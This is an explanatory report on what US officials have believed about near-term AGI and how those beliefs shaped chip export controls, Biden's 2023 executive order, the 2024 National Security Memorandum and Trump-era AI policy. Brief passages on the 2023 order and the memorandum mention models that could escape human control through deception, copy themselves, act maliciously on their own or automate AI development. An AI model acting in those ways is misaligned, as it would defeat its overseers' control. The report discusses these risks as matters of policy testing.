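# What governments believe about near-term AGI, and how officials' views shape AI policy

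## What AGI means, who advises the White House on it, and how a belief becomes policy

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do almost any cognitive task a human can. Several AI companies have said they mean to build one, and governments have had to form some view of when they might succeed. An official who expects AGI in three years has more reason to act quickly on military computing, chip exports and jobs than one who expects it in thirty. In the United States, home to most of the leading developers, presidents, White House advisers and intelligence chiefs have spoken about the question since 2023 and have disagreed, sometimes within the same administration.

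### Definitions and dates

Part of the disagreement about AGI is over what the term means. Ben Buchanan, President Biden's former special adviser on AI, who thought AGI was near, described it in March 2025 as a system that can do "almost any cognitive task" a human can do. Marcus quotes the phrase in *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI* to dispute Buchanan's estimate of when AGI will arrive. METR's *AGI*, a briefing paper from a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, sets a harder test. It requires AI to automate the vast majority of non-physical work at expert level, including complex projects that take months. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". A few definitions use financial or economic measures instead of ability, such as $100 billion in profits or world economic growth of 10 percent.

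One forecaster can honestly give two dates under these definitions. METR tracks the length of task, measured by how long a human professional needs for it, that an AI agent completes half the time. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the policy research organization RAND, report that this length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Suppose a forecaster expects the trend to hold. She is willing to call a system AGI in Buchanan's sense once it can manage nearly any task that takes a person a working day of eight hours. For METR's sense she waits for a three-month project, or roughly 500 hours. Getting from eight hours to 500 takes six doublings, which is three and a half years. She has one view of the technology and two dates for AGI. (The sum is only an illustration. METR's measure covers software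 tasks, and success half the time is well short of expert reliability. If each doubling took four months, the gap would shrink to two years.)

The two definitions also differ in timing, since "can do" and "automates" may describe different moments. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages: first a capability exists, probably inside the company that built it; then people use it in ordinary products and workflows; and finally it affects productivity, employment or the balance of power. These stages can be far apart. When American factories electrified, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. Still, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

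The RAND review's main finding is that estimates have moved earlier whichever method produced them.

| What the forecasters estimated | Earlier estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers: machines outperform humans at every task | 2060 (2022 survey) | 2047 (2023 survey) |
| AI researchers: full automation of labor | 2164 (2022 survey) | 2116 (2023 survey) |
| Metaculus, a public forecasting site: AGI | about 2070 (in 2020) | about 2033 (in early 2026) |
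| Models that project from computing power | about 2050 (in 2020) | about 2030 (later updates) |

The direction of the forecasts is more trustworthy than any of the dates. In one survey, changing the definition from outperforming humans to fully automating labor moved the median by 69 years. Metaculus needs a concrete test to settle its question, and that test sets a lower bar than many definitions do, which makes its forecast date earlier. The 2047 figure comes from a 2023 survey, so it is a poor guide to what researchers think now. The review also found too few settled forecasts to show how reliable today's forecasters are. Older predictions give little reason for confidence because they tended to place AGI about 15 to 25 years ahead regardless of when they were made, though the data behind that finding are limited. Sarma and colleagues drew only on published work, and they disclose that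 language models drafted most of their text, which the human authors then checked and revised.

Different definitions explain only some of the disagreement about AGI. The review found that people with similar training, in the same organizations and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions. They disagree about whether more computing power and data will be enough for current methods to reach AGI, how quickly the economy would absorb such a system, and how much AI would speed up its own development. Officials will therefore still get several answers even if they ask experts to agree on terms first.

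Three more terms need defining. Superintelligence, written as one lower-case word, means AI that exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. "Super Intelligence", written as two capitalized words, is the term that replaces "Artificial Intelligence" under an order President Trump signed on September 29, 2026, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). He gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*. A federal document about "Super Intelligence" may therefore concern ordinary AI, such as a chatbot at a benefits office. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the label passes to new models as they appear.

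### The offices

No single office in Washington is in charge of AGI policy. The National Security Council handles national security policy for the president, and the Office of Science and Technology Policy advises him on science and technology. Under its director, Michael Kratsios, the science office led the development of the AI Action Plan, the administration's 2025 program for AI, and oversees its implementation, according to the House Science Committee (2026).

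The White House AI adviser, or "czar", has a title but no department. Trump chose the venture capitalist David Sacks for the role in December 2024 (Lai and Lowenkron, 2024, *Trump names David Sacks as White House AI and crypto czar*). Sacks was a special government employee, which limited him to 130 days' service. He left in March 2026 to co-chair the president's council of outside science advisers (Mitchell, 2026, *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*). In October, Trump gave the title to Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence (DNI), and put him in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI (Duster, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*).

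The Director of National Intelligence (DNI) oversees the 18 US intelligence agencies. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 divided the government's work on AI security, according to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, an organization that places technical experts in federal offices. Under the memorandum, the DNI sets priorities for collecting and analyzing intelligence on foreign AI. One man has held both that job and the White House's coordinating role since October.

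The National Cyber Director advises the president on cybersecurity and has an office of a few dozen people, which reportedly drafted much of the June 2026 executive order on AI security. Treasury protects the financial system. It had little to do with AI policy at the start of 2026, but the June order put it in charge of a clearinghouse that finds software flaws and coordinates their repair. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with their developers. The order gave CAISI's parent agency only a consulting role, though an outsider would expect CAISI to be central to this work. CAISI's head, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, as Collins (2026) reported in *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*.

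Formal duties are a rough guide to influence. Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, coordinated the AI agencies for eight months of 2026, according to The Information's *White House Moves to Fill 'Void' on AI and Cyber Policy*. Stephen Miller succeeded her in November, according to the White House's *President Trump Names Stephen Miller as 33rd White House Chief of Staff* (2026). Dawn's *White House AI policy adviser Krishnan to leave position* (2026) reports that Sriram Krishnan, another senior AI adviser, announced in June that he would leave at the end of the month. Such turnover can change the White House's view of AGI even if no official changes their mind.

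### Routes from belief to policy

Appointments matter because they determine who writes the first draft of a policy. Three days after taking office in January 2025, Trump gave his science adviser, his AI adviser and his national security adviser 180 days to produce an AI action plan, according to the copy of the order on Counsel Stack, a legal database. Those advisers' views on AGI could shape the plan before any agency commented on it.

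Views about AGI also reach officials through company briefings. Horizon reports that in April 2026 Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned the heads of major AI and technology companies about security before the release of Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability. Officials can hardly avoid such meetings, because developers know things about their unreleased models that nobody else does. But developers also have a stake in what officials believe. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology*, a critique of the industry, argues that the supposed race to AGI has turned Washington into the companies' "chief enabler" and given governments an excuse to neglect the harms of existing systems. Sarma and colleagues raise the narrower worry that the firms forecasting AGI soonest are often those investing most, so their spending does not independently confirm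 their forecasts.

Early access lets officials examine models for themselves. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump's order of June 2, published in the Federal Register, calls for a framework under which developers may give the government a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The framework applies to any "covered frontier model", which the director of the National Security Agency designates based on a classified test of hacking ability. Because the framework is voluntary and the order disclaims any mandatory license or permit, officials see only what developers agree to show them.

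Presidents use orders and memoranda to turn beliefs into instructions. These bind agencies directly but hardly bind companies, and the next president can undo them, as Trump began to do with Biden's AI rules in January 2025. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, interprets the executive order and national security memorandum of June 2026 as a turn toward caution by an administration that had at first left companies fairly free to act as they chose.

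Congress can also require a study by law, as it did in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2019, which created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Studies are slow, but a legal deadline can force an agency to write down a view that its leaders would rather leave vague.

The shortest route from belief to policy is a conversation between a company's chief executive and the president, which can bypass every office described above and may leave no public record. Some executives, including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, have a kind of standing access because they sit on the science advisory council that Sacks co-chairs. After leaving his White House post, Sacks reportedly intervened to delay an earlier version of the June order.

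Each of these routes alters a forecast before it becomes policy. Sarma and colleagues point out that two officials who accept the same forecast may still choose different policies because they weigh security against innovation differently or face different constraints.

### What counts as evidence of belief

Public remarks are the easiest evidence to check because they have a date, a speaker and exact words. They show what position an official was willing to defend, but not whether he or his colleagues believed it. Readers may also read too much into them. For example, Bessent called Mythos's capabilities a "step function change", which is a strong judgment about one model but not a prediction of when AGI will arrive.

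Reported private remarks may come closer to what someone really thinks, because the speaker was not performing for the public, but they reach the public secondhand. In May 2026, *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) reported that Bessent had privately expressed alarm at the slow pace of AI policy, and described a turf clash between him and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. A month later, unnamed sources told Axios for *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) that Cairncross thought Treasury was too involved, while Bessent's camp thought Cairncross lacked urgency. Bessent's alarm may well have been sincere, but it was also useful in the dispute, and outsiders have no transcript of his remarks.

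A formal assessment is a written judgment that a government body issues through its own process. It is the best evidence of what an institution believes, as distinct from what its leaders believe. But it covers only the question that someone asked. The classified test under the June order measures hacking ability, so even a startling result would not show when AGI will arrive. Assessments can also be secret, so an agency that has published nothing may have written a great deal. They also go out of date quickly, and Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s.

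Actions are harder to fake than statements, particularly when a government has to give something up to take them. Goldman (2026) reported in May that the Trump administration was close to adopting the kind of oversight it had criticized under Biden, and a reversal like that is better evidence of a changed mind than a speech. It is harder to say what the new belief was, because the term AGI does not appear in the June order. A president who expected AGI within two years could have signed it, and so could one who thought AGI was fanciful but wanted to stop criminals from using Mythos against a rural hospital.

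## The Biden White House prepares for more capable AI, 2023 to January 2025

The Biden administration also acted on advanced AI without mentioning AGI. Between October 2022 and January 2025 it restricted the sale of AI chips to China, obtained safety promises from the leading developers, required them to report their largest training runs, set up a body to test their models, and told the national security agencies to adopt AI faster. Its senior advisers took seriously the chance that very capable AI would arrive within a few years, but they also had other reasons for nearly all of these actions, mainly concern about China.

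### Chip export controls

Training a modern AI model takes an enormous number of calculations on specialized chips, and the American company Nvidia designs most of the best ones. On October 7, 2022, the Commerce Department began requiring a license to sell the most advanced chips to China, which in practice meant a ban. The same rule restricted sales of the machines that make such chips and the help Americans could give to Chinese chip factories.

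Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser for the whole term, was the policy's chief architect. In Schneider's *Jake Sullivan*, an interview for the newsletter ChinaTalk, he says he created a White House directorate for technology and national security "from whole cloth" and treated chip controls as his own responsibility. The aim was to stay several generations ahead of China in semiconductors and AI, according to The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026). Sullivan called his method "small yard, high fence", meaning strong protection for a few critical technologies.

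Commerce justified the 2022 rule by pointing to China's use of advanced computing for weapons of mass destruction, faster military decisions, autonomous military systems and surveillance. None of those uses requires AGI, and the rule came almost eight weeks before ChatGPT. However, Nguyen, who interviewed Sullivan for The Verge, reports that a Situation Room exercise in 2022 considered the possible arrival of AGI. The exercise shows that officials thought the possibility worth rehearsing, but it is weak evidence of how likely they thought it was.

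The controls grew because companies adapted to them. The 2022 rule covered chips that were fast at both calculating and exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded by making versions for China that calculated just as fast but had slower connections. In October 2023 Commerce dropped the connection test and set the limits by processing power instead, so the rule applied to the new versions too. In December 2024 it added controls on the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips depend on. A week before leaving office, the administration issued the "AI diffusion rule", which extended licensing to most of the world and sorted countries into three groups. The rule also restricted exports of model weights, the learned numerical values in a trained model, for the most powerful models whose developers had not released the weights publicly.

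Sullivan explained the rule to reporters on January 13, 2025 (White House, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre*, 2025). He said officials had worked on it for almost a year. They wanted to keep the frontier of AI in the United States and among its close allies while letting other countries buy the hardware to use AI. They set a 120-day comment period, which left the next administration to decide what to do with the rule.

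By then, large language models had changed, or at least broadened, the purpose of the controls. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*, a podcast interview from mid-2025, Sullivan recalled that the models made officials rethink "what exactly is inside the yard". The host, Nathan Labenz, objected that the justification had kept expanding, from denying China specific military applications, to denying it the ability to build frontier models, to denying it the capacity to run as many AI "workers" as the United States. He asked whether ordinary Chinese people might reasonably conclude that America wanted to deny them an AI doctor. Sullivan said America did not want that, but he argued that China's technology companies have such deep ties to its military that nobody could enforce a rule allowing chips for civilian use but not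 for military use.

### Company commitments and the 2023 executive order

At home, the administration began by getting AI companies to make promises that were not legally binding. In July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed at the White House to have insiders and outside experts test new models before release, to protect model weights from theft, and to develop ways of marking AI-generated content. Eight more companies joined in September. Some of the promises dealt with familiar problems such as bias and privacy, but those about particular models applied only to systems more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4. The dangers to test for included a model's ability to copy itself.

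Biden went further in the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), issued on October 30. Most of the order concerns matters that would need attention even if AI stopped improving, such as discrimination, privacy, workers' rights and the government's own use of the technology. In one section, Biden prepared for more capable AI by using the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives the president powers over industry, to make companies report to the government when they trained, or planned to train, a sufficiently large model. They had to describe how they protected it from theft and how it had performed in safety tests.

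The order set the reporting threshold at 10²⁶ elementary calculations, or operations, over the course of training. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³. Companies also had to report any computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second. At full theoretical speed, such a cluster would reach the main threshold in about eleven and a half days. Real clusters run at well under half that speed, so a month is more realistic.

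When Biden signed the order, no publicly known model reached its main threshold. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold. But the computation used to train leading models was growing four- or fivefold a year, so officials could expect the next generation to exceed it. Epoch AI estimates that the first model to do so was Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, in February 2025. Trump had already rescinded the order on January 20, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

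A computation threshold is a crude measure of danger, because better algorithms can produce the same ability with fewer operations. But it shows that the drafters expected larger models soon, and thought that these would be more capable and that some might be dangerous in new ways. The order never mentions AGI. Its definition of a dangerous model covers help with biological weapons and powerful cyberattacks. It also covers models that could escape human control through deception, which few people in 2023 would have listed among present-day harms.

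### The AI Safety Institute and the Geneva talks

A government can make little use of companies' reports if it cannot check them. On November 1, 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris announced an AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI, within the Commerce Department. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their models before release. By the end of the year, it and its British counterpart had jointly tested a model from each company.

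The institute had no power to demand a model or to block one. On an October 23, 2024 press call, a reporter raised the weakness of voluntary arrangements and asked whether the administration wanted to turn the companies' promises into law. According to the White House's *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach* (2024), a senior official replied that discussions with Congress were continuing and that the administration's new memorandum covered the government's own commitments.

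The administration wanted to talk to China about AI while restricting Chinese access to chips. Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed to a dialogue on AI risk when they met near San Francisco in November 2023, and officials from both countries met in Geneva the following May. Sullivan (2024), in *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*, called the meeting "candid and constructive". It produced no agreement, and the Chinese side used it to complain about American restrictions. In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. That principle addresses a danger of putting existing AI into military systems, and it would make sense regardless of when AGI arrives.

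### The National Security Memorandum

The fullest written evidence of what the administration expected is the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which the 2023 order required and Biden signed on October 24, 2024. *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, calls the nearly 40-page memorandum by far the most comprehensive statement of its kind. A classified annex deals mainly with threats from adversaries.

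The public text does not mention AGI or give a date by which AI might reach any particular level of ability. It comes closest to a forecast on the second page. The drafters conceded that nobody can predict technology with certainty, but wrote that the forces behind recent progress "show little sign of abating". They listed better algorithms, more efficient hardware, industry's growing willingness to spend, and larger training datasets, and concluded that AI "may continue to become more powerful and general-purpose". That wording is consistent with both AGI in 2027 and ten years of steady improvement without AGI.

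Other passages imply that the drafters expected rapid change. The drafters told agencies to plan for large-scale AI when building computing facilities, and predicted that one shared, general system might replace many single-purpose tools. They wanted tests of "current and near-future AI systems", and some of those tests were for abilities well beyond those of a 2024 chatbot. The AI Safety Institute was to check whether a model could carry out malicious behavior on its own, and whether it could automate the development of other models with dangerous abilities. The second test matters for timelines because many of the shortest forecasts assume that AI will build better AI. Because the instructions covered frontier models, they would apply to each new generation without revision.

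On the press call, one official said more directly that the policy rested on the premise that frontier AI was "poised to shape geopolitical, military, and intelligence competition". Officials feared that if the government moved slowly, it could face a strategic surprise from a rival such as China. CSET's *The National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence*, a collection of reactions from Georgetown University analysts, also cites rivalry with China as part of the motive.

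Most of the memorandum consists of tasks, and many of them had deadlines.

| Days allowed | Date due | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | November 23, 2024 | Defense and intelligence officials form a working group on buying AI |
| 45 | December 8, 2024 | Agencies' chief AI officers form a coordination group |
| 90 | January 22, 2025 | The White House and the DNI's office review intelligence priorities to improve detection of foreign threats to US AI |
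| 120 | February 21, 2025 | The National Security Agency becomes able to run rapid classified tests of models' hacking ability; the Energy Department seeks to do the same for nuclear risks |
| 180 | April 22, 2025 | The AI Safety Institute seeks to test at least two frontier models before release and publishes guidance for developers |
| 210 | May 22, 2025 | Agencies draw up a plan for classified tests of chemical and biological risks |
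| 270 | July 21, 2025 | The institute makes the first of its annual reports to the president on model testing |
| 540 | April 17, 2026 | The White House issues guidance on biological and chemical research done by computer |

Only the working group and the coordination group were due before Biden left office. The remaining deadlines fell under his successor, who had not yet been elected when Biden signed the memorandum. Even so, the memorandum outlasted the 2023 order, and in mid-2025 Sullivan noted that the Trump administration had not discarded it.

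### What Sullivan said about pace and risk

Sullivan spoke about timing more freely than the administration wrote about it. He presented the memorandum at the National Defense University on the day Biden signed it, and called the speed of change in AI "breathtaking". He gave protein folding as an example. Scientists had worked out the structures of about 150,000 proteins by 2018, sometimes after years of work on a single one, and by 2022 Google DeepMind's AI had predicted hundreds of millions. He warned that a military or intelligence application of AI "could look fundamentally different six weeks from now".

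He then said that the experts he consulted disagreed. Some expected capabilities to keep growing exponentially and thought the great change could come "well within this decade". Others thought that progress had reached a plateau or soon would, and that the real work lay in applying what already existed. Sullivan did not choose between these views. He said his job was to prepare for the whole range of places AI might be in "2025, 2027, 2030, and beyond", using the years as planning examples rather than predictions. He did take a position on electricity, saying that the country would risk falling behind unless it added tens or even hundreds of gigawatts of clean power within a few years. He would have had little reason to ask for that much if he expected a plateau.

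By January 2025 he sounded more urgent. At the January 13 briefing, a reporter asked him to name the greatest geopolitical threat to the United States. He mentioned China and Russia, but said the most consequential thing happening in the world was "the scale, pace, and breathtaking speed with which AI is going to transform" it. He said AI would work either for the country or against it, and that the United States had to stay ahead and help write the rules.

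Five days later, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) published what it called a "catastrophic" warning from Sullivan, though none of the sentences it quoted from him use that word. He said the results could be "dramatic, and dramatically negative" if the country failed to manage AI, and he listed the spread of extremely powerful weapons, mass disruption of jobs and an avalanche of misinformation. He also said, "I personally am not an AI doomer." Some of the most alarming language in the article came from its writers, including the phrase "God-like powers" and a comparison that made the Manhattan Project look tiny.

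Labenz later asked Sullivan how soon he expected powerful AI. Sullivan said there was a "distinct possibility" that it would arrive within a couple of years, that he had taken this very seriously in office, and that policy had to allow for it. He did not think it was certain to arrive by 2027, 2028 or even 2030. People often misremember their past views as closer to their present ones, but this answer matches the October 2024 speech well. In March 2025, Buchanan, Biden's AI adviser, described the period in more definite terms than Sullivan.

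### The call for an AGI "Manhattan Project"

One official body outside the administration, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, did name AGI in late 2024. Congress created the commission in 2000 to advise it on the security effects of trade with China. The Democratic and Republican leaders of the House and the Senate each choose three of its twelve members. Most are former officials, congressional aides or people from business and policy institutes. They are not AI researchers and do not speak for the intelligence agencies.

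The first recommendation in the commission's November 2024 annual report was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Leading AI, cloud and data center companies would receive long-term government contracts, and the defense secretary would give the project's supplies the highest priority rating, so that factories would fill its orders ahead of others. The commission defined AGI as AI at least as good as humans in every cognitive domain, and added that it would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The first part resembles most definitions of AGI, but an AI that surpassed the best humans at every task would be much closer to superintelligence.

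The report offered little evidence for so large a proposal. It described China's investment in AI, its chip industry and its military ambitions at length, but it did not estimate when AGI might arrive or establish that Beijing had a program to build it. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the chief executive of the defense software company Palantir, told Reuters that China was racing toward AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely found nothing in the report to support that claim.

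Supporters could reply that proof of a secret program might come too late, and that the first country to have AGI could gain a permanent advantage. But a public American crash program, meant to win a race to AGI, might start that race. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, made a version of this objection, arguing that China would not stay passive while the United States built such a system and might sabotage it. The Biden White House did not take up the crash program proposal in its last two months. Though the recommendation is weak evidence about when AGI would arrive, it strongly suggests that AGI had entered official debate in Washington.

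### How far short timelines explain the policy

Biden's officials privately told Axios's reporters that they worried about ethics, misinformation and jobs, but that every move was meant to stop China from getting ahead in AI. The officials spoke anonymously, and the reporters paraphrased them. Their account fits the administration's record, since its chip controls were legally binding while its arrangements for testing American models were voluntary.

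Fear of China and belief in short timelines are hard to separate, because a race matters more if the prize is large and near. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen*, an essay on the later decision to sell China better chips, argues that the case for strict chip controls depends on superintelligence being imminent. If it isn't, the controls may fail to hold China back while costing American firms the world's largest chip market. The essay also claimed that AI progress had plateaued, which was wrong, but the argument about controls can hold without that claim.

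Labenz made a related point to Sullivan, saying he thought the controls would limit China for a few years, but that if AGI had not arrived by 2030, China might have built its own chip industry by then. Sullivan defended the controls by saying that advanced chips help to build weapons and intelligence tools at any level of AI, and that a country should not hand them to its main competitor. This argument does not depend on when AGI arrives, and it is enough to justify a small yard of restricted technologies. It is a less convincing defense of the diffusion rule, which covered most of the world and makes more sense if the next few years of AI development matter more than the decades after.

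The reporting threshold and the tests for self-copying and automated AI development are the measures best explained by a belief in short timelines. They addressed dangers that existing models did not yet pose, and neither rivalry with China nor present-day harm would have been enough to justify them. But they also cost little. An adviser who puts the chance of AGI by 2028 at 20 percent can support a small testing institute as readily as one who puts it at 80 percent, so we cannot infer from the institute's existence which view prevailed.

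If Biden's advisers had been sure that AGI was coming within three years, they would probably have pressed harder to make testing mandatory for companies and started sooner on the government's own use of AI. Sullivan told Labenz that he used AI tools far less as national security adviser than after he left, even though he worked on AI policy every day in that job.

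## A former White House adviser says AGI is near, March 2025

Biden's officials never put a date on AGI in their published documents. Six weeks after they left office, Ben Buchanan, the former White House special adviser for AI, gave a rough date in an interview with Ezra Klein, a New York Times columnist and podcast host. The Times published the interview on March 4, 2025 as "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming".

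Buchanan was a professor before he joined the White House in 2021, and he belonged to the small group that pushed for the chip export controls. His last job there was to coordinate the Biden administration's actions on AI, according to his profile at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. He now teaches at Johns Hopkins University.

### The forecast, the summary and the headline

Buchanan told Klein that he expected "extraordinarily capable" AI systems within a couple of years, "quite likely during Donald Trump's presidency". He disliked the term AGI, though he thought it would fit. He was not sure that AI would quite meet the usual definition in the next four years or so, but he expected something like it, with systems that would work across many fields and outdo people in some of them. When Klein asked whether they could replace people in mentally demanding jobs, Buchanan said they could, or at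 least in key parts of those jobs.

Buchanan was therefore fairly confident about something close to AGI but unsure about AGI itself. Klein was more confident, saying that people in AI companies and in government kept telling him AGI was two to three years away, and that he believed them. The headline went further, presenting an expectation as something the whole government knew. Buchanan was a private citizen by then, and was not speaking for the Trump administration or reporting any agency's finding.

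Later summaries of the interview added another date. The Understanding AI newsletter article *Nobody knows what to do about AGI* described Buchanan as expecting transformative AI before the end of the decade.

| Whose words | What would arrive | When |
|---|---|---|
| Buchanan | Extraordinarily capable systems, close to AGI | "Quite likely" before Trump's term ends in January 2029 |
| Buchanan | AGI by the usual definition | Unsure that it would come by about March 2029 |
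| Klein | AGI | Between March 2027 and March 2028 |
| Understanding AI, summarizing Buchanan | Transformative AI | Before the end of the decade |
| The Times headline | AGI | No date |

None of these deadlines had passed by December 2026. Buchanan also gave no probability, and people use "quite likely" for probabilities as different as 60 and 90 percent.

### The evidence from inside the White House

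Buchanan knew that many people dismissed talk of AGI as corporate hype. He answered that he had seen very clear "trend lines" in the White House, where he had no corporate interests to serve. He did not claim to have seen anything secret, such as a classified program or an intelligence report on when AGI would arrive.

He explained the trends more fully in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in late 2025. The strongest early evidence, he said, was a 2020 paper on "scaling laws" by Dario Amodei and colleagues, some of whom later founded Anthropic with Amodei. The paper found that language models improve predictably with more computing power. OpenAI's GPT-3, released the same year, was further evidence that a large investment in computing would produce more capable models. If that relationship holds, anyone who knows how much computing power companies plan to buy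 can estimate how much better their models will get. Buchanan had applied this idea to policy by the summer of 2020, when he argued in the magazine Foreign Affairs that Washington should worry less about data and more about computing power.

All of that evidence was public. Scaling laws predict how accurately a model will guess the next piece of text, but not when it will be able to do a lawyer's job, so forecasters have to use their own judgment for that step. The AI Now Institute cites a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, published the same month as the interview, in which 76 percent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This result is compatible with Buchanan's forecast, since he was predicting something short of full AGI and companies were never limited to scaling.

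There is also good reason to doubt that the government knew more than the companies did. At an event three months before the Klein interview, recorded in CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024), Buchanan said the Pentagon had paid for earlier revolutionary technologies, including nuclear weapons and the early internet, and so had understood them well. Private companies paid for frontier AI, and he admitted that many officials understood it less well. He later told ChinaTalk that for basically his whole time in the White House, staff could not use frontier AI models on government computers, "even on unclassified networks".

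His position gave him some distance from the industry, but that distance has since shrunk. In the same ChinaTalk interview, he disclosed that he advises Anthropic and other AI and cybersecurity companies. He did not say when that work began. His 2020 article shows that he had already reached his main conclusion about computing power by then, but readers who trusted him because he was outside the industry now have a little less reason to.

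At the CSIS event, while still in office, Buchanan described the new general-purpose systems "without getting into the AGI discussion". Twelve weeks later he discussed AGI at length. He may have grown more confident because companies had released new models in the meantime, but more likely he was freer to talk after leaving office. If so, the absence of the term AGI from Biden's documents is poor evidence that nobody in the White House expected it.

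### Why he thought it urgent

Most of Buchanan's case was about national security. He told Klein that AGI, or something close to it, would bring "profound economic, military and intelligence capabilities," and that the United States had to keep its lead.

Hacking was the example Buchanan knew best. He had written two books on it. An attacker usually needs a flaw in a piece of software, and finding a new one takes rare skill. An AI system that could find flaws on its own would let a government or a criminal gang attack far more targets. Software companies could use the same system to repair their code before selling it, so Buchanan thought defenders might eventually gain the advantage, after a substantial and dangerous transition. In a Pentagon contest in 2016, machines could find and exploit flaws but were far worse at it than the best humans. By 2025, he told ChinaTalk, a Google system called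 Big Sleep had found significant flaws that nobody had known about.

Spy agencies collect more satellite images and intercepted messages than their analysts can examine, and a capable AI system could go through them all. But an agency has to reorganize its work to benefit, and Buchanan feared that American agencies would be slow to do so. He compared AI to the tank, which the British and French developed in the First World War and the Germans used to overrun Europe in the Second. Similarly, American companies might invent the most capable AI, but another country's military might learn to use it first.

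There are uses of AI, he said, that "I want the United States to have before China does, full stop" (quoted in Legal Tech News, *The Race for AI Supremacy Is Fundamentally About National Security*, 2025). He did not think better models would be enough to achieve this. He told ChinaTalk that a lead in computing power gives a country time, and that a country that wastes the time gets "zero points".

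That partly answers a question from Marcus, a cognitive scientist, who asked in his response to the interview what a country would gain by reaching AGI six months early. The gain might be a superweapon that nobody could copy, or it might be "a modest uptick in GDP". Marcus suspected that rivals would copy almost anything built on language models. Buchanan in effect conceded with his tank example that being first to invent something may bring little benefit. His case therefore depends less on AGI than it first appears, since the government could adopt existing models faster whether or not AGI was near.

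Buchanan and Klein discussed the prospect that many people's careers will change if AI can take over key parts of demanding mental work by 2029, but Buchanan had no worked-out plan for this. He also warned that unchecked use of AI could lead to "a fundamental encroachment on rights", a danger that existing systems already posed.

### A large claim and a small policy

Klein believed the forecast, which was why the policy bothered him. He said that conversations about AI would begin by describing the most transformative technology "perhaps in human history" and then become vague when someone asked what to do. "Is this policy debate about anything?" he asked. Almost everything the Biden administration had asked of companies was voluntary, he said, and the one real request was for safety data. Yet investors such as Marc Andreessen had attacked the administration for holding AI back.

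He was slightly unfair about the safety data, which the 2023 executive order required companies to report. But Buchanan later cited one chief executive's estimate that complying took only about one day of one employee's time a year.

Buchanan replied that officials needed "intellectual humility" and should understand what a policy would do before adopting it. He argued that one could consistently "draw the lines on the graph" and conclude that the technology was coming soon "without having the 14-point plan" for 2027 or 2028. He said AGI was not going to arrive while Biden was president, so his team had tried to build a foundation for the next administration. In his view, chip controls were worth imposing early because they provided more time, and the AI Safety Institute would let the next administration test models and decide for itself how much to regulate.

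This reasoning is sound. A doctor can see that a patient is getting worse before she knows which treatment will work. But officials who expect AGI as soon as Klein does cannot wait until they understand it well, because policy takes time to put in place. Buchanan's group arrived in January 2021 convinced that computing power mattered, and the first chip controls came out 21 months later, in October 2022. At the same speed, a policy proposed on the day of the Klein interview would have taken effect in December 2026, three months before Klein's window for AGI opened.

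The plan also relied on the next administration keeping what was already in place. In December 2024 Buchanan had predicted "far more continuity than not", but Trump revoked the executive order on his first day in office.

A harsher version of Klein's complaint is that a government that believed what Buchanan said would have nationalized the AI companies or banned their work. The companies were saying they would build machines that could upset the world's balance of power, and on this view even a one-in-ten chance of superintelligence by 2028 would justify either step.

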